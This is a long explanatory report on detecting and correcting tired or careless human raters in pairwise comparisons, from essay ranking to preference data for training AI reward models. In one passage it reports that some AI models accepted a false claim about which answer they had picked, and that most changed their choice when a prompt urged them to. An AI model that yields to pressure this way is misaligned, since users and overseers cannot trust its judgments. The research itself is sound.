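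*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* compared 72 people who scored spoken answers from TOEFL, a test of English, under four combinations of shift length and session length. They scored about 14,000 recordings, including 5,446 that already had an agreed score, so the researchers could measure accuracy. On average, raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions scored faster, more accurately and more consistently. Accuracy and consistency were highest with a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions.

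Those sessions were four times as long as ITU allows, and accuracy was high overall. Two-hour sessions did better than the other arrangements in the study, but that doesn't show they are better than half-hour ones. The raters also scored one recording at a time, which probably takes less effort than holding two essays in mind. Half an hour is therefore a cautious default for the essay project. A team with few raters could reasonably try 45 minutes, as long as it compares early and late answers.

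Scores can also drift during a long session without becoming more random. *Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests* found that people's ratings of sounds rose slightly towards the end of a long test. Comparisons should be less affected by this drift because they don't require raters to keep a constant standard.

### Short breaks within a session

*Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) tested breaks too short to count as the end of a session. The researchers recruited 270 Mechanical Turk workers for one of three tasks: rating Wikipedia articles, deciding whether to merge database entries, or quickly identifying the subjects of images. Each task had at least an hour of work available. Some workers occasionally got a comic to read, others got a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings, and the rest got no breaks.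 The researchers adjusted pay to be equal across the groups.

Whether breaks kept people working longer depended on both the task and the type of break. With the Wikipedia articles, the regression results imply that workers completed about three times as many tasks with the game as without breaks, and about four and a half times as many with the comic. With the database entries, only the comic had a clear effect. With the images, the game roughly halved the number of tasks completed, and the comic made no significant difference. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suspect that a break is just a distraction when each judgment is quick and easy.

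Accuracy improved slightly with breaks, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 30 workers in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The result supports offering short breaks to keep people from quitting, but not relying on them to keep answers accurate. For the essay raters, who have agreed to do 50 pairs, an optional pause halfway through each session is enough. A compulsory game would use up time and might break their concentration.

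### What different checks can detect

No single check detects every kind of poor answer. The table shows the average results for five imaginary raters. The careful rater is right on 80% of ordinary pairs and 95% of the easier pairs with known answers, and the tired rater has half the careful rater's scale. Repeated pairs appear the second time with the sides swapped. A circular choice means preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The last column assumes three essays evenly spaced in quality, where the careful rater judges neighbouring essays correctly 80% of the time.

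| Rater | Same choice on a repeat | Known answers right | Left side chosen | Circular choices among three essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 68% | 95% | 50% | 8% |
| Tired | 56% | 81% | 50% | 18% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always clicks left | 0% | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| Always picks the longer essay | 100% | depends on the pairs | 50% | 0% |

A rater who always picks the longer essay looks more reliable than a careful rater on two of the checks, because a simple rule is easy to follow consistently. Comparisons with known answers can reveal this habit if the better essay is sometimes the shorter one.

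### Repeated pairs

Repeating a pair shows whether the rater makes the same choice twice, and this check works even for matters of taste. Swapping the sides the second time is important because otherwise a rater who always clicks left would appear perfectly consistent.

The careful rater's 68% agreement follows from the 80% accuracy. Two independent answers match when both are right (64% of the time) or both are wrong (4%). Raters who remember their first answer will agree with themselves more often, so high agreement on pairs repeated after a few minutes may reflect memory.

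Real raters can be about this inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

People who had originally called one answer "much better" chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". With so few repeats, this difference could easily be due to chance, and the margin of error on the overall 68% is at least ten percentage points either way. The researchers then used only the strong preferences, 291 of the 821 judgments, to train and test their reward model.

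People could also answer "about the same" on the repeat, which apparently counted as a disagreement, so not every mismatch was a reversal. The two answers were three days apart, so the study didn't measure fatigue within a session, but it gives a rough idea of how consistent raters are when they aren't necessarily tired. A team that finds 68% agreement has no reason to assume that its raters have stopped trying.

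To measure fatigue, the team has to compare how consistently raters answer repeated pairs early in their sessions with how consistently they do so late in their sessions. Repeating a pair at the start and end of the same session is a weaker test, because the rater is tired for only one of the two answers. In the example, agreement would fall from 68% to 60%, instead of to 56% when the rater is tired for both. In the essay timetable, a pair can come back in the same half of the next session, which also gives raters at least a day to forget what they chose.

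Asking raters to repeat a comparison is a better check than asking them to confirm their earlier choice, because people can fail to notice when someone has swapped their choice for the other option.

### How many repeats a check needs

A few repeats cannot show a moderate decline. If the true rate of agreement is $p_1$ early and $p_2$ late, the number of repeats needed in each period is about:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

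The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the calculation is $7.84 \times (0.16+0.21)/0.01$, or about 290 repeats early and 290 late. The table gives the repeats needed for other falls, and the accuracy each fall implies if answers are independent.

| Fall in agreement | Fall in accuracy | Repeats early | Repeats late |
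|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 89% to 85% | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| 80% to 70% | 89% to 82% | 290 | 290 |
| 80% to 60% | 89% to 72% | 79 | 79 |
| 80% to 50% | 89% to 50% | 36 | 36 |

The essay timetable has four repeats per rater, or 20 early and 20 late across the ten raters. If the share of repeats given the same answer fell from 80% to 70%, this check would detect the drop only about one time in ten. Even if every rater began answering at random halfway through each session, it would miss the change about half the time. A proper test would need 580 repeats, more than the 500 pairs in the whole job, and would take each rater another 87 minutes.

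The ordinary answers provide a better test and require no extra comparisons. The analyst can calculate scores from nine of the raters, count how often the tenth picks the higher-scoring essay early and late in the sessions, and repeat this for each rater in turn. Random order makes early and late pairs equally hard on average. Detecting a halved scale takes about 170 answers from each period, and the timetable supplies 250. Errors in scores based on so few comparisons make the fall in agreement look smaller than it is, so the real power is lower than these figures imply. In matters of taste, a rater may disagree with the others for good reasons, but a change in agreement from early to late is still informative.

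With this check available, the four repeats per rater mainly help spot extreme behaviour. For example, a rater who contradicts all four has probably been clicking the same side each time.

### Pairs with a known answer

To make a pair with a known answer, the team can take an essay that isn't in the ranking and spoil a copy, for example by deleting its conclusion or shuffling its paragraphs. Anyone who reads both versions should prefer the original. These pairs should look like all the others, or raters will save their attention for the test pairs.

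Known-answer pairs can detect fatigue with fewer comparisons than repeats. When a rater's two answers to a repeated pair differ, either could be the mistake, and two mistakes can cancel out, whereas a wrong choice on a known-answer pair is always a mistake. If the raters' scale halves, as in the earlier table, detecting the change would take about 85 known-answer pairs in each of the early and late periods, compared with about 235 repeats in each. But if the known-answer pairs are too obvious, even a very tired rater will get them right, and the check will detect only raters who don't read at all.

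Three pairs with known answers are too few to judge a rater. Someone clicking at random gets all three right one time in eight, and a careful rater who gets 95% of such pairs right misses at least one about one time in seven.

Johnston and colleagues used an unusual known-answer check. The two software-recommended policies in the final question were sometimes identical, and the researchers removed anyone who still expressed a preference. The check works only if the form allows an answer such as "no preference", and it would miss raters who read just enough to notice that the options match.

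The three puzzles in the middle of the questionnaire were another check, because people had to type their answers. The researchers didn't require correct solutions, but they removed people who gave replies that looked automated, such as random strings of characters. That check may be less useful now that a chatbot can write a sensible reply in seconds.

### Response time

Very fast answers are good evidence that a rater hasn't read the candidates. Two 150-word essays take 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so someone who answers in ten seconds has skipped most of the text. Johnston and colleagues removed people who took less than 15 seconds over the first question or averaged less than 3 seconds on the rest. Their main result held with cut-offs of 30 and 5 seconds, but higher cut-offs left too few people to analyse.

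A cut-off of 3 seconds is very lenient. Each question showed 14 figures per policy, so someone averaging 4 seconds could stay in the study after looking at only a few of them. A strict cut-off could remove people who decide quickly but consistently, as one of Walland's examiners did. Someone who takes a break and then clicks at random can pass any cut-off.

A gradual fall in response times is harder to interpret, since practice and carelessness both make people faster. If answers get faster while accuracy on pairs with known answers stays the same, practice is the more likely cause.

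Slow answers don't reliably identify difficult pairs either. People often choose faster when they have a strong preference, and in *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to use this to train better reward models. In simulations, their method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data when it used response times. They then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, by treating each person's faster choices as stronger preferences. The method performed poorly, and they concluded that response time was "not a useful signal" of preference strength in this dataset.

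They suspect the cause was how MultiPref recorded time. The response times may have included the time workers spent rating the strength of their preference, judging separate qualities and explaining their choice. Agreement between the four people who judged each pair was a much better signal, and using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. A planner who wants to use response times should record when the rater makes the choice, before any follow-up questions, and compare each rater's times only with that rater's other times on texts of similar length.

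### Sides, runs and circles

When the items in each pair are randomly assigned to left and right, a careful rater should choose the left about half the time. Over 50 pairs, only about 3% of raters would choose the same side 33 or more times by chance. Someone who clicks left without reading on one pair in five will choose the left about 30 times, which isn't unusual enough to notice. But if all ten raters do this, they will choose the left about 300 times out of 500, well outside the range of 228 to 272 that chance normally produces. Sides are therefore worth counting for the whole group as well as for each rater, and separately for early and late answers.

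Long runs of answers on the same side can reveal a rater who starts clicking on one side partway through a session, even if the overall count of left and right answers looks normal. When sides are randomized, the team knows how long these runs should be by chance, so they are easier to interpret than the lengthening runs of identical labels in the study of Setswana tweets. Among raters who each give 50 careful answers, about one in six will have a run of eight or more on the same side, and about one in a hundred will have a run of twelve or more. A check for long runs won't catch someone who alternates between left and right.

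Circular choices suggest carelessness because no single ranking can fit them. But a careful rater can also make them by preferring A to B for its argument, B to C for its style and C to A for its evidence. If the answers come from different people, circular choices may just reflect different tastes.

In the essay timetable, no rater can make a circular choice, because nobody sees an essay in two different pairs. To make one possible, the team would have to ask a rater to compare each essay in a pair they have already judged with a third essay. This adds two comparisons, while a repeat adds one. Detecting a halved scale would take about 160 such sets early and 160 late, or 640 extra comparisons, compared with about 470 using repeats. Circular choices are a more practical check when raters already judge every pair in a small set, because no extra comparisons are needed.

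### When a check fails

The team should first make sure the check is sound. If several raters fail the same known-answer pair, the essay marked as worse may be the better one, or the instructions may be unclear. If the whole group chooses the left essay too often, the software may have been placing stronger essays on that side.

If each of the five checks wrongly flags a careful rater 5% of the time, the team should expect two or three false alarms among ten raters, even if everyone works well. A single failure is a reason to look at the rater's other results and add a few known-answer pairs to the next session. If someone fails several checks, a replacement can judge the same list of 50 pairs, so that every essay still appears ten times.

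If a rater's answers look poor only in the second half of each session, the team can keep the early answers and ask someone else to judge the late pairs. If most raters get worse in the second half, the team should shorten the remaining sessions, for example from 30 minutes to 15, because replacing individual raters won't help. Rested raters should then repeat as many of the late pairs as the budget allows.

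The team should set its rule for excluding raters before looking at the ranking, so that it isn't tempted to remove those who disagree with the expected result. ITU has such a rule for people who score pictures. The analyst counts how often each person's score is far from the group's average for the same picture, normally more than two standard deviations away. The analyst rejects anyone for whom this happens on more than 5% of scores, if those scores are split fairly evenly between too high and too low. This removes people who are erratic in both directions but keeps those who are always harsher than the others.

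ITU says to apply the rule only once, and only to groups of fewer than about 20 non-experts. Applying it repeatedly would be risky, because each removal makes the remaining scores more alike, and the next person is then more likely to look unusual. ITU also requires researchers to publish the average scores before and after any removals. The rule needs adapting for pairwise comparisons, but reporting the results before and after removals is just as useful. If removing one rater changes the ranking a lot, the team probably needs more comparisons.

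The team should also plan for lost answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgments, or 16%, because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Johnston and colleagues recruited 250 people and kept 193, a loss of 23%. Both studies recruited strangers online, so a team that knows its raters may lose fewer. At those rates, the essay project would lose the work of about two raters in ten, so it makes sense to have two more people ready before the first session.

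## What poor answers do to the result, and how to correct for them

Even a well-run project gets some poor answers. The harm they do and how to correct for them depend on whether they are random or biased in one direction.

### The cost of random answers

Suppose that careful raters prefer A to B with probability $p$, and that the lapse rate, or share of blind clicks, is $\lambda$. Half of the blind clicks go to A by chance, so A's observed share of wins is:

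$$p_{\text{obs}}=(1-\lambda)\,p+\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $p_{\text{obs}}-\tfrac12=(1-\lambda)(p-\tfrac12)$. A's margin over one half is multiplied by $1-\lambda$ but never changes sign, so the right candidate still wins in the long run. The number of comparisons needed scales with the inverse square of the margin, so blind clicks multiply it by about $1/(1-\lambda)^2$. At a lapse rate of 30%, a 70% preference looks like 64%, and by Lee's rule of thumb, detecting it takes 134 comparisons instead of 66.

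| Lapse rate | Margin that remains | Comparisons needed | Careful answers that 50 such answers are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.2 times as many | 40.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.6 times as many | 32.0 |
| 30% | 70% | 2.0 times as many | 24.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 2.8 times as many | 18.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 4.0 times as many | 12.5 |

The last column helps a planner decide whether to ask a tired rater for 50 more answers or a fresh one for 25. If the fresh rater never clicks blindly, the 50 tired answers are worth more as long as the tired rater's lapse rate is below 29%. If the fresh rater clicks blindly 10% of the time, that threshold rises to 36%. Fatigue that halves the scale reduces the value of the answers more than most of the lapse rates in the table do. On a pair that a fresh rater gets right 80% of the time, 50 answers at half the scale are worth only about 15 at full scale.

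The planner will rarely know the lapse rate well enough to apply the threshold. If careful raters always get the known-answer pairs right, someone with a lapse rate of 30% gets 85% of them right. After 20 such pairs, the standard error on that figure is 8 percentage points, or 16 points on the lapse rate. A new rater is usually safer unless training one is expensive, especially since a second person is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

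Blind clicks also shrink large differences in score proportionally more than small ones. At a lapse rate of 30%, the log-odds fall by about 30% for a pair that attentive raters would split 60 to 40, but by half for a pair they would split 95 to 5. An ordinary Bradley–Terry analysis will therefore make the best and worst candidates look closer to the rest than they are.

The same arithmetic applies to training language models on comparisons. *ROPO* (2024) proves it for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Such papers usually count reversed answers, called flipped labels, instead of blind clicks. A blind click matches the answer it replaces half the time, so a lapse rate of 30% reverses about 15% of the labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) calculate in *Provably Robust DPO* that training needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$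 times as many comparisons when a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is reversed. This is the multiplier in the table, with $\varepsilon=\lambda/2$.

### Choices that people did not recognise as wrong

Asking raters to review their choices helps them correct a mistake only if they notice it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well people notice when a choice they didn't make is presented as their own. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices on a page that normally showed only the answer they had picked. For four of the pairs, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their selection.

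Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In one pair, about why Lucifer is called the morning star, a participant had chosen an explanation involving the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

In 21% of the swapped trials, the explanation drew on the answer on the screen. In 34.5%, it drew on the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though they didn't report the swap. Most of the other explanations were too vague to trace to either answer. Some participants therefore seem to have remembered what they liked without noticing the swap.

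The 91% result is a good reason not to rely on a confirmation page to catch a misclick or a fault that mixes up the two sides. But it is not an error rate for comparisons. The software had recorded the original choices correctly, and participants didn't see the two answers side by side again, so nobody knows how many would have chosen differently the second time. Participants also judged only 20 pairs, so fatigue is an unlikely cause.

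Wu also told fifteen AI models that they had picked the answer they had actually rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake, while the others accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. When the prompt instead urged them to change their choice, the typical model did so 91% of the time. Replacing tired raters with these models would therefore have introduced a different weakness, though newer models have since overtaken most of them.

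### Reward models trained on bad labels

Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons of chatbot answers, then used the altered data to train reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The main measure was the reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in pairs held back for testing. This margin halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Those reversal rates are equivalent to lapse rates of about 33% and 65%, on top of any errors already in the dataset.

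Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher, was much slower to fall.

| Labels reversed | Equivalent lapse rate | Fall in accuracy | Correlation between length and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

The lapse formula predicts much of the difference between margin and accuracy. At a lapse rate of 33%, a pair that careful raters split 95 to 5 appears as 80 to 20. The gap between the two answers' scores should halve, but the better answer stays ahead. A smaller margin therefore mainly means that the model is less confident, not that it has picked the wrong winners.

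Still, a small drop in accuracy can hide a larger change in how a model ranks individual pairs. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs the opposite way from a model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Two models trained on the original labels would probably disagree on some pairs too, so the reversed labels may not have caused all of these changes.

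The growing correlation with length is more worrying, because the reversals were random and favoured neither long nor short answers. Length is easy for a model to learn, and the model may still learn it from noisy data when it can't learn subtler signs of quality. With 50% of labels reversed, the labels contain no information, and the ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15 as the scores bunched together. A rank correlation, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores, was 0.39. This isn't comparable with the 0.16 for clean labels, but it means the model still tended to rank longer answers higher.

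Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the clean model, which was trained on the original labels. Choosing from more answers improved the clean model's picks by 0.335 points, but didn't improve the picks of a model trained with 50% of the labels reversed. The corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress. Using the clean model as the judge favours its own picks, but that doesn't explain why the corrupted model's own scores were misleading.

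Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, whereas reversing them on the clearest 30% left most of it intact. Tired raters also make more mistakes on close pairs, but the first result shows a worst case rather than the likely effect of fatigue. The experiment reversed every label on those pairs, while a tired rater who can't tell two answers apart is closer to choosing at random.

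A second set of simulations, in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), compared random answers with a milder mistake. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on comparisons with seven grades, from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. When random grades replaced a quarter of the labels, average accuracy on a standard test fell from 84.3% to 80.4%. Accuracy was 75.7% with half the labels replaced, 72.2% with three-quarters and 53.2% with all of them.

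When Afsharrad and colleagues instead moved grades one step up or down, accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when every grade was moved. Each grade was equally likely to move in either direction, although they describe this as a systematic shift. A one-step move can't reverse a preference, because "slightly better" can become at worst a tie. The model therefore stays accurate when raters are unsure how strong a preference is. The simulation didn't include raters who consistently favour one kind of answer.

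### Errors that point one way

A rater who wants to finish may start picking whichever answer is shorter, comes first or looks most familiar. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared the effects of such a habit with those of random mistakes. They trained a language model by DPO on the same public dataset, after reversing some labels either at random or in favour of the shorter answer. The table shows how often the model then favoured the preferred answer in test pairs.

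| Labels reversed | At random | In favour of the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of the labels in favour of shorter answers did more damage than reversing 40% at random. The figures don't fall steadily, so some of the variation must come from the training runs, but errors favouring shorter answers did more damage than random errors at every rate.

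It is less clear whether human raters make such errors often enough to matter. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human comparisons, people chose the second answer more often than the first, with a difference of 5.1%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, so the difference doesn't necessarily come from a habit of choosing the second one. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of chatbots in several languages, repeated 10% of its pairs with the sides swapped, and people gave consistent answers more than 90% of the time. Students comparing each other's projects in *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) showed no detectable preference for the last projects they had seen.

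People seem to rely more on position when they have more to read. In 2009, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange began to show answers with equal scores in random order instead of oldest first. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change to measure the effect of position. Older answers were up to 30% more likely to be chosen when listed first than when the order was random, and the preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page. This is an effect of cognitive load, though, not of time spent judging.

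There is little direct evidence that raters take more shortcuts the longer they work. In the online experiments with up to 30 choices, careless answering increased only a little. Among the students who labelled Setswana tweets, Abdulmumin and colleagues found that runs of five or more identical labels became more common from the fifth batch, mainly for two of the three students. As with the average runs, a change in the mix of tweets could explain this. In the Danish travel survey, people relied most on the left-hand option in the first question, which is the opposite of what fatigue would produce.

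If a project shuffles its pairs, it can check whether raters rely more on a shortcut as their sessions go on. The analyst compares how often raters pick the shorter candidate early and late in their sessions. Because the pairs are shuffled, the candidates themselves could cause a difference only by chance. In the essay project, with 250 answers from each half, this test would reliably detect a rise from 50% to about 62%, but it would usually miss a smaller one.

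### When raters share the same lean

If some raters lean towards short answers and others towards long ones, averaging cancels much of the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that it won't cancel when raters work under the same conditions and those conditions push them the same way. Suppose a share $f$ of the answers come from raters in an altered state, such as distress or exhaustion, which changes the chance of preferring A by $\delta$. The average preference is then:

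$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

Here $p_0$ is the preference without the altered state. If 20% of the answers are affected and each is 15 percentage points more likely to go to A, an even pair becomes 53 to 47. The number of raters doesn't appear in the formula, so a million answers would still give 53%, with more apparent certainty. Checking raters' agreement won't reveal the problem either, because the affected raters agree with each other.

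A reward model that fits these answers exactly will score A about 0.12 units higher than B. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, subject to a penalty for drifting from the original model. The odds of producing A instead of B grow by a factor of $e^{0.12/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the penalty's strength. With $\kappa = 0.1$, they more than triple. A small lean repeated across many pairs could therefore become obvious in the finished model.

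Shared conditions also make the answers less independent. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes the average less precise, but the three-point shift would remain even if all the raters were independent.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. The numbers they give are illustrations, not measurements. Most of the evidence of strain comes from people who moderate violent or abusive content, and there is much less about people who compare chatbot answers.

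The proposed pilot would give 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions to three versions of one open language model, taken from successive stages of training. If comparisons had taught the model to use comforting language, that language should be concentrated in its replies to distressed users. Finding that pattern would show that the measures work, but it wouldn't establish the cause, because developers might have trained for it deliberately. Establishing the cause would take an experiment on raters or records of what each rater had seen before each answer. Companies rarely publish such records.

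Researchers could test for ordinary fatigue more simply by randomly assigning the same pairs to the start or end of people's sessions and comparing the average preferences. Detecting a shift from 50% to 53% would take about 4,350 answers at each end, which is feasible for a large AI developer but not for an exam board with fifteen examiners.

### Giving tired answers less influence

The most direct correction for random error is to let the scale vary. The analyst replaces the single scale in the Bradley–Terry model with one for each rater, multiplied by a factor for each part of the session:

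$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_r\beta_t(s_A-s_B))}$$

Here $\alpha_r$ depends on the rater and $\beta_t$ on the half of the session, with $\beta$ fixed at 1 for the early half. With ten raters, this means estimating 11 numbers. A separate scale for every rater in each half would mean estimating 20, with only 25 answers for each. Fitting the model gives an answer at half the scale half as much influence on the scores, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the weights.

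As in the choice surveys, this works only if the pairs come in random order. The method also penalises unusual taste. A careful rater who prefers plain prose when everyone else likes ornament will get a low scale and lose influence.

If nobody recorded which rater gave each answer, the analyst can still give late answers less weight. When the poor answers are blind clicks and the pairs are fairly close, the best weight for late answers is about $1-\lambda$. The table shows how many careful answers 25 early and 25 late answers are worth together if only the late ones include blind clicks.

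| Late lapse rate | Late answers discarded | All answers weighted equally | Late answers weighted by $1-\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | 36 | 37 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 31 |
| 70% | 25 | 21 | 27 |

At moderate lapse rates, the weight given to late answers hardly matters, and discarding them wastes good information. Discarding them is better than counting them in full only when most of them are blind clicks. Lower weights can make the result worse if raters are still learning, because the late answers may be the best ones. If the error consistently runs in one direction, lower weights reduce it but don't remove it.

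### Modelling lapses and habits

For raters who judge carefully but sometimes click without looking, the analyst can instead add a lapse rate to the model, using the formula for $p_{\text{obs}}$ with the Bradley–Terry probability in place of $p$. The data must include some very unequal pairs or pairs with known answers, because lapses and a low scale have almost the same effect on close pairs. Setting the lapse rate too high makes the model exaggerate the differences between candidates.

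Chowdhury and colleagues apply a similar correction to AI training. Training normally minimises a loss $L$, a penalty for fitting a label badly. They replace it with:

$$\hat L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{recorded}}-\varepsilon\,L_{\text{opposite}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If 15% of the labels are reversed, the correction multiplies the penalty for the recorded label by 1.21 and subtracts 0.21 times the penalty for the opposite label. On average, the errors from reversed labels cancel, leaving the penalty that clean labels would have given. This removes the bias in the scores, but training still needs more comparisons than it would with clean labels.

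In one test, a small language model learned to write positive film reviews from labels, 40% of which had been reversed at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, its reviews averaged 0.78 without the correction and 0.94 with it, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. The test was favourable because the reversals were random and the researchers knew how many there were. For real data, they suggest trying several values of $\varepsilon$ and keeping the one that best predicts held-out comparisons.

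Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels varies widely across public datasets and approaches 50% in the worst, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a reversal depend on the pair. This is more realistic, but with only one answer per pair, it is hard to tell a mistake from a minority view.

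A correction designed for random errors can make results worse when the errors all lean one way. Cho and colleagues tested Dr. DPO, a method meant to tolerate bad labels, on labels reversed in favour of shorter answers. With 20% of labels reversed, it was right on 49.2% of test pairs, compared with 54.3% for ordinary DPO. With 40% reversed, it fell to 44.9%, worse than guessing. Their own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose fit depends on small details of the model, scored 58.3% with 20% reversed but only matched ordinary DPO with 40% reversed.

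When the analyst knows which habit to look for, the model can include it. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, start from an earlier model called CrowdBT, which gives each rater $k$ a reliability $\eta_k$:

$$P_k(A \text{ beats } B)=\eta_k\,p+(1-\eta_k)(1-p)$$

This is the lapse formula again, with $\eta_k=1-\lambda_k/2$. Someone who always clicks left gets a reliability of about one half, so the model treats all their answers as noise. That is reasonable for a person who never reads, but it wastes the good answers of someone who clicks left only when tired.

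The alternative, factorBT, assumes that each rater judges some pairs on their merits and the rest by irrelevant features, such as the side of the screen. Bugakova and colleagues tried it on 13,856 judgments of which of two passages was harder to read, then added simulated raters who always chose the first passage. Of the methods they compared, only factorBT stayed accurate as the number of simulated raters grew to match the number of real ones. CrowdBT was steadier in another test, where half of the added raters favoured the left and half favoured one search engine's results, but the researchers couldn't explain why.

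Correcting for raters' preference for one side is safe if sides were assigned at random. Correcting for length is riskier because a longer response may really be better, so removing the whole effect of length would remove part of what people value. If the pairs were shuffled, a planner can instead estimate a separate length effect for late answers and remove only the difference between early and late. This leaves in place any bias that raters had from the start.

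### Asking again

New answers are the best remedy when a few pairs decide the result, but using them to replace only the dissenting answers inflates the majority's share. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A, and the analyst replaces the other 40 answers with answers from new raters. If the new raters have the same tastes as the original 100, 24 of the 40 will choose A, and A's share will rise to 84% even though nobody made a mistake. Keeping all the old answers and adding the new ones leaves the expected share at 60%.

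The new raters should be rested and should not see the earlier answers. If the original raters may share a bias, the new ones should also work under different conditions, such as in the morning or for a different contractor. Otherwise, they may repeat the bias.

### What the dataset has to record

Most of these corrections rely on information that a project has to save as the answers come in.

| Correction | Who answered | When in the session | Which side | Other requirements |
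|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale for each rater | Yes | No | No | Raters who judge some of the same candidates |
| Lower scale or weight for late answers | No | Yes | No | Random order |
| One lapse rate for everyone | No | No | No | Very unequal pairs or known answers |
| Correction for a side habit | Yes | No | Yes | Random placement |
| New answers | Yes, to avoid asking the same person | No | No | The original candidates |

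According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, public datasets often include the time of each answer but less reliably identify the rater, and they usually omit workload and breaks. Without rater identities, timestamps can show that answers changed between March and May, but not whether someone was on their fifth pair or their two-hundredth. The dataset Wu used labels the two answers in each pair "chosen" and "rejected", so the labels don't show which one was on the left.

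An analyst with such a dataset can fit a common lapse rate or measure how strongly the labels favour long responses, but can't attribute either to fatigue. A new project can avoid this by saving an anonymous ID for each rater, the time and position of each answer in the session, and the side on which each response appeared. If the pairs were also shuffled, a developer could train one reward model on early answers and another on the same number of late ones, then compare their margins on the same test pairs. A clearly smaller margin from the model trained on late answers would suggest fatigue, even if the two models' accuracy were almost the same.
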